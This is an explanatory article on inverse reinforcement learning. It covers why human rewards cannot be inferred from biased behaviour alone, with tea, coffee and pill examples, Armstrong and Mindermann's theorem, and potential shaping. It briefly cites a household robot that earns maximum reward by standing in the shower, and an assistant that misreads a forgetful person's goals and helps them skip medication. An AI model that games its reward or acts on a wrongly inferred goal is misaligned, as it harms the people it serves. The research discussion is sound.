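# What must be assumed to infer human rewards from biased behaviour

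## What does it mean to infer a reward from biased behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person, or any other agent, wants from what the agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with observed behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. Revealed preference in economics and psychology has a similar aim, as it also treats choices as evidence of what people value.

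In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) stated it formally and gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under that assumption, a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which they treated as a key issue.

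A second difficulty is that people do not behave optimally. Some of their mistakes are random and average out over many observations, but others are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention time-inconsistency (dropping a plan when a nearer temptation comes up), loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. A systematic error recurs in the same direction, so an observer who does not know about it will tend to mistake it for something the person wants. The behaviour then has at least two explanations, because the person could be pursuing one goal well or a different goal badly.

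### Decisions, policies and planners

The usual setting for IRL is the Markov decision process, a model of someone who acts repeatedly in a world that responds. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the person has taken a certain action in the present one. The word "Markov" means that earlier history makes no difference to those chances. A reward function R and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, complete the model. If the person passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, and so on, the total reward, or return, is

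R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as it would now.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the person's action in each state. How good an action is depends on both its immediate reward and what follows. Coffee at ten in the evening may taste better than tea but still be the worse choice because it leads to a sleepless night. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on.

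Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for the process that turns a person's reward into a policy. They treat it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's competence and biases. A planner and a reward together form a candidate explanation of the behaviour, which fits if the planner turns that reward into the policy the person follows. Observation can reveal at most π, so an observer who already predicts every action correctly learns nothing from watching further, and may still have no idea which p and R lie behind the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward fits every policy under some planner, so an observer can narrow down the reward only by restricting the planners, the rewards or both.

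### Why not copy the behaviour?

Because the reward is so hard to infer, one might prefer to learn the person's policy directly, without working out what they want. This is enough for some purposes. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes using IRL to imitate a person from using it to understand what they want. The inferred reward must match the person's real intentions if the purpose is to understand them, but it need not if the purpose is imitation, as long as it helps with the imitation.

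Inferring a reward is useful mostly for situations that the data do not cover. A policy records what someone did in the circumstances they faced, while a reward can be used to predict or recommend behaviour in new ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its older counterpart in econometrics, give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past sales offer hardly any guide to what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what car buyers value and used this to compute how the market would respond to untried tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

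The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. It estimates how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Besides prediction, the arguments for inferring the reward are that it is often a much shorter description of a task than the policy, that it is easier to interpret, and that a machine that has it can outperform the person who supplied the data.

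Biased behaviour strengthens this last argument but also makes acting on it riskier. Suppose a person forgets an evening pill one day in five. A machine that copied the person exactly would skip the pill equally often, while an assistant with the correct reward would remind the person to take it. But an assistant that inferred the reward by assuming flawless behaviour would infer that the person does not want the pill on some evenings, and might help the person avoid it. A machine that optimises a wrong reward can therefore do much worse than a copy, which does about as well as the person. Regret measures this damage as the return of the best policy minus the return of the machine's policy, both under the true reward.

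### Boltzmann rationality

To get from behaviour to reward, an IRL method needs some assumption about the planner. The commonest assumption that leaves room for mistakes is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality. In state s the person chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available in s. The number β is the rationality coefficient. (Econometricians often use the same letter for the discount factor.) At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the best action takes an ever larger share of the choices. If one of two actions is better by one unit, the person picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. Skalse follows the common practice of allowing only positive values. Nothing in the formula requires that, and a negative β describes someone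 who tends to choose the worse option: at β = −1 the better action gets only 27%.

Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the natural logarithm removes the denominator and leaves a simple relation:

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

An observer can calculate the log-odds on the left-hand side from counts, but cannot observe either of the two quantities multiplied together on the right.

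The formula also leaves open why the choices vary. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives a rule of this form in two ways. In the econometric version, the person makes no mistakes. Each option has a steady reward plus a passing whim that the observer cannot see, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. If the whims follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the choices look random to the observer, in the proportions the formula gives. In the machine-learning version, there are no whims, but the person gets a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of their choices. Kang shows that, with matching scales, the two versions give the same distribution of observed states and actions, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. Unlike the Q-value defined above, both versions include the randomness of later choices in the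 value of the present one, but for a single choice with no consequences this difference disappears and the formula is the same.

A third reading treats the less valuable choices as optimisation errors, and Rawat and Rust attribute this reading to an early Bayesian form of IRL. The three readings differ on what, if anything, the person got wrong, and on the econometric reading the person made no error.

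None of these models describes a systematic bias. Boltzmann rationality makes an action less likely the more reward it gives up, so it cannot account for a serious mistake that someone makes nearly every time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. An algorithm that assumes a positive β will infer a strong preference from the repeated mistake, and more data will only make that wrong estimate more certain.

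### Tea and coffee

A single choice with no later consequences shows the problem at its smallest. Every morning a person takes either tea or coffee, and over a long period the choice is tea 73% of the time. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), which is about 0.99, or 1 in round figures. Because nothing follows from the choice, the Q-value of each drink is just its reward, and Boltzmann rationality says only that

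β × (reward of tea − reward of coffee) = 1.

Any pair of numbers whose product is 1 fits the data perfectly.

| β | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee | What the pair says about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers tea and chooses rather noisily |
| 2 | 0.5 | Prefers tea and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers coffee and tends to choose against that preference |

The disagreement between the first two rows does not matter to someone who wants to make the person a drink, because tea is the best choice under both. Their rewards differ only by a positive factor, and multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless in a process that never ends, because it raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ). (If the person can end the task early,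 the constant does matter, because it rewards either staying or leaving.) Armstrong and Mindermann therefore regard these two ambiguities as unproblematic.

Rescaling only part of a reward function, however, can change which choice is best. Suppose the same person also picks cake over fruit 73% of the time in the afternoon. If β is the same at both hours, the two preferences are equally strong. If β is half as large in the afternoon, the preference for cake is twice as strong as the one for tea, so if only one can be satisfied, it should be the one for cake. An observer who doesn't know how β varies between situations can therefore rescale part of the reward function without noticing.

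The third row is a sign flip, in which the person has the opposite preference and consistently acts against it. This reverses the practical advice, so anyone who acts on the wrong row will serve the wrong drink every morning. More ordinary explanations can produce the same count. The tea may be at the front of the cupboard, and the person, half asleep, takes whatever is closest, or they may wrongly believe that the coffee has run out. Intermediate ambiguities, such as reward shaping, leave behaviour unchanged in one environment but can change it in another.

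### Identification and estimation

Observing more mornings settles part of the matter, because it gives a more precise estimate of the log-odds, which equal the product of β and the reward difference. After 100 mornings with 73 cups of tea, a 95% confidence interval for the long-run share runs from about 64% to 82%, and the interval for the log-odds runs from 0.55 to 1.44. After 10,000 mornings with the same share, the interval for the log-odds runs from 0.95 to 1.04. This is a question of estimation, meaning how closely a finite sample can determine a quantity that the data bear on.

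Identification concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. Observing infinitely many mornings would determine the product exactly, but it would not rule out any of the three rows of the table, because each predicts the same share of tea. Statisticians call a quantity point identified if unlimited data would narrow it to one value, and partially identified if the data would leave a set of values. If β is known to be positive, the sign of the preference is identified but its size is not. If β is known to be 2, the reward difference is identified as well. If β may have either sign, the data rule out little beyond indifference between the drinks.

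Studies of IRL often treat the two questions separately. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that work on identification mostly describes the whole set of rewards that fit a policy. Its method uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from that set, then bounds the error in estimating that reward from a finite number of demonstrations. The bound is useful because it makes the target of the estimate explicit, but it covers only the distance between the estimate and the selected reward. That reward is the person's own only if the selection rule happens to be right.

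To choose among the rows of the table, an observer needs side information, meaning information beyond the record of choices and the description of the environment. A prior over rewards and β could make the third row improbable, on the ground that people seldom act against their own wishes. With a model of a particular bias, such as a habit of reaching for the nearest item, the observer could estimate how much of the 73% is due to the layout of the cupboard. Tasks with a known reward, such as choices between a larger and a smaller sum of money, could show how reliably the person takes the better option, and the observer could then apply the resulting value of β to the drinks. The person could also give more direct evidence of the reward, such as by answering a question or sending a drink back. Finally, the observer could make a normative assumption, a judgement about what counts as an error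 that behaviour alone cannot establish, to classify taking the nearest box as either a mistake or a reasonable wish to save effort.

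## Why can behaviour alone not separate what a person wants from how they err?

The tea drinker's choices fitted several preferences because the rationality coefficient β could take any value. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the Boltzmann formula and allow the planner to be any function from rewards to policies. They also assume the observer fully knows the environment and the policy, so the result does not depend on a shortage of data.

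### Any reward fits any policy

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. They also prove that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R satisfies p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p returns π when given R. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it returns π for some reward. Knowing the whole policy therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced the behaviour under any reward.

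A Bayesian observer, who starts from prior probabilities and updates them on the evidence, runs into the same obstacle. The probability of the policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Each term P(π | R, p) is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 otherwise, so the likelihood of the behaviour under R is just the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into it. Without a prior over planners the observer cannot compute this number, and with one, the answer depends on the prior.

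Armstrong and Mindermann describe the theorem as an instance of the is-ought gap, David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without some further premise. Behaviour is the "is" and the reward is the "ought". The comparison works well for errors, because to call an action a mistake is to judge that the person ought to have done something else. It works less well if a person's wants are psychological facts, as their memories are. The reward is then another "is", and the same mathematics shows that one kind of fact does not settle another. This is common in science and may call for more evidence rather than a value judgement.

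### What the ambiguity can cost

An assistant that gives up on finding the reward can achieve little by looking instead for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that discovers it gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower. If every reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to human behaviour by treating it as a corrupted version of the optimal policy.

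The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. For example, a doctor has prescribed someone a pill for every morning and every evening. The two states, morning and evening, alternate whatever the person does, and the two actions are to take the pill and to skip it. Suppose an assistant makes these decisions for one day. Let R give +1 for each pill taken and −1 for each pill skipped. The best policy earns 2 under R, by taking both pills, and 2 under −R, by skipping both. If the assistant's policy earns G under R, it earns −G under −R, so its regret is 2 − G under R and 2 + G under −R. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more.

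The maximum regret in this example is 4, since there are two decisions and rewards run from −1 to 1. An assistant that tosses a fair coin for each decision never has an expected regret above 2, which is half the maximum, as the theorem allows. An assistant that follows a fixed rule can have a regret of 4, because some reward function gives −1 to every action it takes and +1 to every action it doesn't take.

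Results like this are called No Free Lunch theorems, after a 1997 theorem of Wolpert and Macready about optimisation. They depend on allowing a very wide range of possibilities. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the signal has no real connection to the true reward. The bound is also for the worst case and does not show how likely that case is.

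*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for any sufficiently rich set of rewards, even a smaller one. Its example has two states and two candidate rewards, one for being in each state. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value.

Everitt and colleagues also tried the milder assumption that only a few states can be corrupt. They constructed cases with n suspect states in which an agent that knew about the limit, and used the signal only as evidence of the true reward, still had a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The assumption was true in these cases, but the agent could not use it to find out which states were corrupt.

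One referee thought Armstrong and Mindermann added little to this part of the argument, according to the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted their paper. The referee saw the planner as playing the same role as the corruption function, and advised them to put more emphasis on their result about simplicity.

### Five explanations of a skipped pill

Suppose the person always takes the morning pill and never takes the evening one. Most people would guess that they want both pills and forget the second when they are tired. The table lists this explanation with four others that produce exactly the same behaviour.

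| Explanation | Morning reward (take / skip) | Evening reward (take / skip) | How the planner chooses | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Highest reward in the morning; always skips in the evening | Take both pills |
| Sign flip of forgetful | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Lowest reward in the morning; always skips in the evening | Skip both pills |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Takes in the morning and skips in the evening, whatever the reward | Anything |
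| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Highest immediate reward | Take in the morning, skip in the evening |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Lowest immediate reward | Skip in the morning, take in the evening |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner, which also served to prove Theorem 1, contains the whole policy, so the reward has no effect. In the greedy pair, the reward contains the whole policy. It is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person always gets exactly what they want. The anti-greedy pair negates both the greedy planner and its reward.

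The sign flip negates both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p produces for any reward the behaviour that p would produce for the opposite reward. The two minus signs in −p(−R) therefore cancel, giving −p(−R) = p(R). So if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, −p and −R fit it equally well.

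The last column contains all four possible combinations of "take" and "skip" for morning and evening. An assistant that knows the person's behaviour perfectly could therefore defend any course of action by picking a suitable row.

### Why short descriptions do not help

Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but a scientist would normally choose the line. A preference for simplicity gets around many other No Free Lunch theorems, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it could also separate what a person wants from how they err.

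They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A prior built on this measure typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so one might expect such a prior to give them low probability.

These pairs require only short additions to a program that outputs any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. The program first applies p to R, which yields the policy π. The indifferent pair then needs an instruction to ignore the input and return π, along with a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a test that returns 1 if π prescribes an action and 0 otherwise, along with a loop that picks the highest-scoring action. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. The length of these additions does not depend on how complicated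 the person is.

If c is the number of bits in the longest addition, each degenerate pair has a program at most c bits longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. So no explanation of the behaviour can be more than c bits simpler than a degenerate one (Proposition 7). A sensible pair and its sign flip also differ in complexity by at most c bits, because adding two minus signs to either one gives the other (Proposition 8).

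Both propositions depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes millions of characters. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of the constructions above adds more than c bits, and they prove the propositions only for those languages. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. This dependence on the language is a weak point in the proof, but it is little help to someone trying to infer a reward, because they would already need to know the sensible pair to design a language that favours it.

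The size of c is a more serious worry. If each bit halves the probability, a difference of 10 bits is a factor of about 1,000, so two pairs of "comparable" complexity can have very different probabilities. The NeurIPS referee who wanted more weight on simplicity made a similar complaint about the submitted version, where the number of pairs as simple as the degenerate ones grew exponentially with the constant. The referee asked for an upper limit on the constant, but the published proofs still rely on intuition for its size. For the sign flip, c should be very small, since in most programming languages the flip takes little more than replacing "highest" with "lowest" and reversing the sign of the rewards.

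Penalising running time counts against the greedy planner, but the penalty can be small. To find the best action, the planner computes the reward of every action, and each time the reward function runs the whole policy to see whether the action matches. With 1,000 possible actions, it runs the policy 1,000 times to make one choice. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise this. One adds the running time to the program length, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time. Under the logarithmic measure, a thousandfold slowdown adds only about 10 bits.

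The indifferent pair runs the policy only once, so neither measure affects it. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also withstand both measures, provided that the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner can then recognise that this program is only a wrapper around the policy, run the policy once and return the result. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch this proof.

They also consider limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward separately. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. In the pill example, a mixed planner could ignore the reward in the morning and be greedy in the evening, with a reward of 1 for skipping the evening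 pill and 0 for everything else.

### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

The propositions show that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that the sensible pair is any longer. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, a simplicity prior would favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). They say that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative, since anyone who could formally define a sensible pair would probably have solved the problem already.

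One argument is that a realistic account of human error must be very detailed. Anchoring, for example, is the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a later estimate. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account must include how strong this pull is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair can be used to compute how much a person loses through their errors in every situation. This loss is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

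This does not establish the conjecture, because the policy is also extremely complicated. The same brain produces the behaviour and the errors, so any program that reproduces the behaviour may already contain a long description of the errors. The conjecture holds only if the sensible pair needs many more bits than the policy.

They next argue that judgements about rationality vary in ways that the person's own behaviour does not determine. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice, and found that people disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. To single out one explanation,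 a program would need additional bits to settle each of these matters.

The number of bits is unclear. Choosing one of 1,000 candidate explanations takes only about 10 bits, so the conjecture requires a great many independent points of disagreement. The submitted version of the paper simply assumed that a description of the person's biases stays complex even for someone who has the policy. The referee who asked about the constant first called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

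Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one. They call this failure indicative rather than conclusive, and it may be weaker evidence than that, because a simple method could exist that nobody has been able to carry out. For example, "find the shortest program that produces this behaviour, and read the wants off its parts" is a short instruction, but no algorithm can find the shortest program in general.

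Critics have argued that the sensible pair might be the shortest program that generates human behaviour, if the brain contains something like wants and a flawed process for pursuing them. A greedy pair would then have to include this program and add a wrapper, which would make it slightly longer. But the shortest program might instead have many parts, none of which is clearly a want or an error. Current evidence does not settle which is true, so the claim that simplicity favours degenerate explanations is still a conjecture.

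The sign flip does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its negative would be only slightly longer, and no observation could change their relative probability. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the same is true of two physical theories that make identical predictions, but that this makes no practical difference in physics because either theory will do for prediction. An assistant deciding whether to hand over the pill, however, needs to know what the person wants as well as what they will do.

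### Would more environments help?

Observing people in more situations does help when they are known to act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh, who showed that an observer can determine the reward, up to a harmless choice of scale and constant, by watching optimal behaviour across environments that together cover every possible way for actions to lead to new states.

The observer learns less from the same experiments when the planner is unknown. Suppose the observer moves the pill box next to the toothbrush in the evening, and the person now takes both pills. We would expect this of a forgetful person, but the greedy explanation also fits if the person gets a reward of 1 for skipping the evening pill when the box is in the cupboard and 1 for taking it when the box is by the toothbrush. This reward seems absurd only if we assume that people do not care where their pill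 box is.

With that assumption added, the experiment excludes the greedy and anti-greedy explanations. It does not exclude the indifferent explanation, in which the reward is zero wherever the box is, or the sign flip, in which the person wants no pills and chooses the worse option whenever they notice the box. This limit is general, because the observer can treat the environment as part of the state. Behaviour in all environments then forms one large policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it as it does to any other.

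*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a more elaborate case. Someone bids for milk or dark chocolate in an auction where bidders do best by bidding exactly what the chocolate is worth to them. The bids rise after the auctioneer mentions a high number and fall after a low one. The bidder may suffer from anchoring, or may be fully rational and enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. Someone who bids more for milk chocolate may also prefer dark, if hearing the auctioneer call milk chocolate "sweet" raises their bids for it and hearing dark chocolate called "sour" lowers their bids for that. Armstrong lists six combinations of bias and preference that produce the same bids.

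An experimenter could let the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. A bidder who enjoys matching numbers would choose a low one, to get that enjoyment at a low price, while a bidder who knows about their own anchoring would choose the price they already had in mind. If the bidder chooses the price they had in mind, explaining the choice as fully rational requires another special taste, and anchoring begins to look simpler. Armstrong replies that it looks simpler only because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they want money and treat equal sums as interchangeable. He also claims that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation of the data, but this relies on Conjecture 9, which goes beyond what he and Mindermann proved.

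### Is the class of planners too wide?

One might blame the whole result on allowing models of the human mind as strange as the indifferent planner. After a talk by Armstrong, Daniel Filan asked whether "preference" should mean something richer than anything in the head that affects a decision. Armstrong agreed, and said that each assumption about how knowledge, preferences and actions are connected rules out a huge number of possibilities, but that the assumptions in his talk did not rule out nearly enough.

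In the pill example, two natural restrictions on the planner rule out some explanations but not all. Requiring that the planner not ignore the reward in every state rules out the indifferent explanation. Requiring that it never pick an action because that action has a lower reward rules out the anti-greedy explanation and the sign flip. The forgetful and greedy explanations meet both requirements but differ about the evening pill, the only point on which this person might need help. Both restrictions are also assumptions about people that the behaviour itself gives no grounds for.

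A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a forum post with an earlier version of the argument, proposed assuming only that people learn from experience. Suppose a small child repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. The observer could infer that the child prefers the cupcake without assuming that any single choice was rational. Learning from experience is a much weaker assumption than rationality and seems more likely to be true of people. It still restricts planners, because without it the child might equally have learned to choose what they dislike.

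Looking inside the person does not remove the need for such assumptions. The same post describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. Its complete algorithm is known. One can say that it wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it, or that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it from an obligation, or that the switch changes what it enjoys. (In a poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann do tell two motives apart from a player's algorithm, but only by assuming that they know what its variables mean.)

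Another commenter replied that the concept of reward might not apply to this machine any more than to a retractable pen. That is a fair point about the machine, but the author answered that accidental influences sway many human values in much the same way. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares the division into preferences and rationality to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats an object as an agent in order to predict it. If the division is such a stance, there may be no single correct reward inside the person for an observer to discover.

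Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had raised much the same difficulty in a 2015 post, before the theorem existed. He described the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations. He thought even this problem was wide open, and that cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that it was not well defined.

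He called the model of error "the main affair" because a machine can do better than the person only if it knows which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Machine-learning models are usually trained to predict accurately, but this does not help choose between the forgetful and greedy explanations of the pill, which predict equally well. Another NeurIPS referee objected that existing methods perform well enough even when they miss the true reward. That defends IRL only as a means of imitation, and a machine that imitated the person would also miss the evening pill.

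Christiano thought inference could still work in a narrow domain, where people can behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors may be roughly right. He expected such a model to be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

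## If the decision rule were known exactly, what would still be missing?

Christiano saw the model of error as the main difficulty. Suppose the observer knows that the person is Boltzmann-rational and knows the positive coefficient β. This leaves only one possible planner, which rules out the sign flip and the degenerate explanations. The observer can divide the log-odds of two actions by β to get the exact difference between their Q-values, but can learn nothing more from the policy. It does not show how much of an action's advantage comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows.

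### Thirty rewards and twenty probabilities

Let V(s) be the value of being in state s before choosing an action. Then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the transition probabilities. In both of the versions that Kang derived, where values include the randomness of later choices, V(s) is (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), and the Boltzmann formula shortens to

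(1/β) log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

(If the person instead values the future as though every later choice would be perfect, the formulas change slightly but the same amount of information is missing.)

Now take a problem with 10 states and 3 actions in each. The reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy also has 30 probabilities, but the three in each state must add up to 1, so only 20 of them are free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this count for any number of states and actions and find that the shortfall always equals the number of states. The missing numbers are the values V(s). Their Theorem 1 says that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any choice of values v(s) whatsoever, exactly one reward function produces that policy and those values:

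R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Nine of the ten missing numbers can matter. The other is harmless, because raising v by the same amount everywhere only adds a constant to the reward.

Skalse also allows the reward to depend on the state that follows, which would make 300 numbers in this example. As long as the transitions stay fixed, only the average reward over the next states affects behaviour, so the 300 numbers reduce to the same 30. If the transitions change, the averages change too, which adds another ambiguity.

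### Potential shaping

All the rewards that fit the same policy are related in a simple way. Take any function h that gives each state a number, known as a potential, and define

Rₕ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s).

Ng and colleagues described this change in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. To see why it leaves behaviour alone, add up the extra terms along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

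[γ h(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ [γ h(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ² [γ h(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …

The term γ h(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γ h(s₁) from the second, and each later pair of terms cancels in the same way, leaving only −h(s₀). The person is already in s₀, so the Q-value of every action available there falls by the same amount, h(s₀). The differences between Q-values stay the same, and so does the policy.

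Suppose someone chooses coffee or tea every evening. Coffee leads to a tired morning and tea to a rested one, and either morning is followed by the same choice. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. Suppose the person's true reward is 1 higher for coffee than for tea, and 2 lower for a tired morning than for a rested one. The advantage of coffee is then 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the person drinks it on 31% of evenings. A potential of −2 on tired mornings and 0 elsewhere turns this reward into the second row of the table by moving the penalty for tiredness from the morning to the drink that causes it.

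| | Coffee | Tea | Tired morning | Rested morning | Predicted share of coffee | Predicted share after a switch to decaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, hates being tired | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 31% | 73% |
| Dislikes coffee | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | 0 | 31% | 31% |

If the coffee is replaced with decaf that tastes the same but does not keep the person awake, the rewards stay the same but the transitions change. The first two rows then no longer imply the same choice of drink. An assistant that had inferred the second row would keep serving tea, and the person would miss a reward of 1 every evening.

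The third row comes from setting v to 0 everywhere in Cao and colleagues' formula, which leaves R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). This reward is a scaled logarithm of the policy, and it fits the behaviour perfectly. Because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, every state has a value of exactly 0 under this reward, whatever the transitions are, so the future never influences a choice. An observer who used this reward would therefore predict that the person will act the same way in every environment, however much the consequences of their actions change. This is a noisy version of the greedy explanation of the skipped pill, in which the reward also contained the whole policy. The observer would have learned nothing more than by copying the behaviour, and could not tell this from the perfect fit.

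Cao and colleagues suggest that many IRL methods tacitly assume the person is short-sighted in this way. Their remark does not apply to methods that calculate the value of later states, such as maximum causal entropy IRL.

### Anchors and restrictions on the reward

A prior, such as one that favours rewards with many zeros, could rank these candidates. To rule some out, the observer needs further facts about the reward. Econometricians usually get them by assuming that the reward for one action, called the anchor, is known in every state. This supplies the ten missing numbers, and Rawat and Rust describe how to recover the rest. The value of a state equals the Q-value of its anchor minus (1/β) times the logarithm of the anchor's probability. Substituting this into the equation for Q gives ten linear equations for the ten anchor Q-values, which have a single solution because γ is below 1.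 The other twenty Q-values can then be calculated from the anchor Q-values and the policy. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value gives the reward.

In practice, the known reward is often set to 0. Setting a single reward to 0 would only fix the scale's starting point, but setting the anchor's reward to 0 in each of ten states assumes that the anchor is equally good in all of them. In the coffee example, getting up is the only action in the morning, so it has to be the anchor there. An observer who assigns a reward of 0 to tea, and to getting up on both tired and rested mornings, will infer the second row of the table and conclude that the person dislikes coffee. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that choice data alone cannot refute this kind of normalisation, although the normalisation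 may change predictions about new circumstances.

The assumption is easier to defend when the person can leave. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied readers of serial fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. According to Rawat and Rust, they assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of 0 and never returns. This let them separate the pleasure of the current chapter from the hope of better ones, and they used the result to work out where to put paywalls. A reward of 0 would still be wrong if, for instance, readers quit to start a rival serial whose quality varies from week to week.

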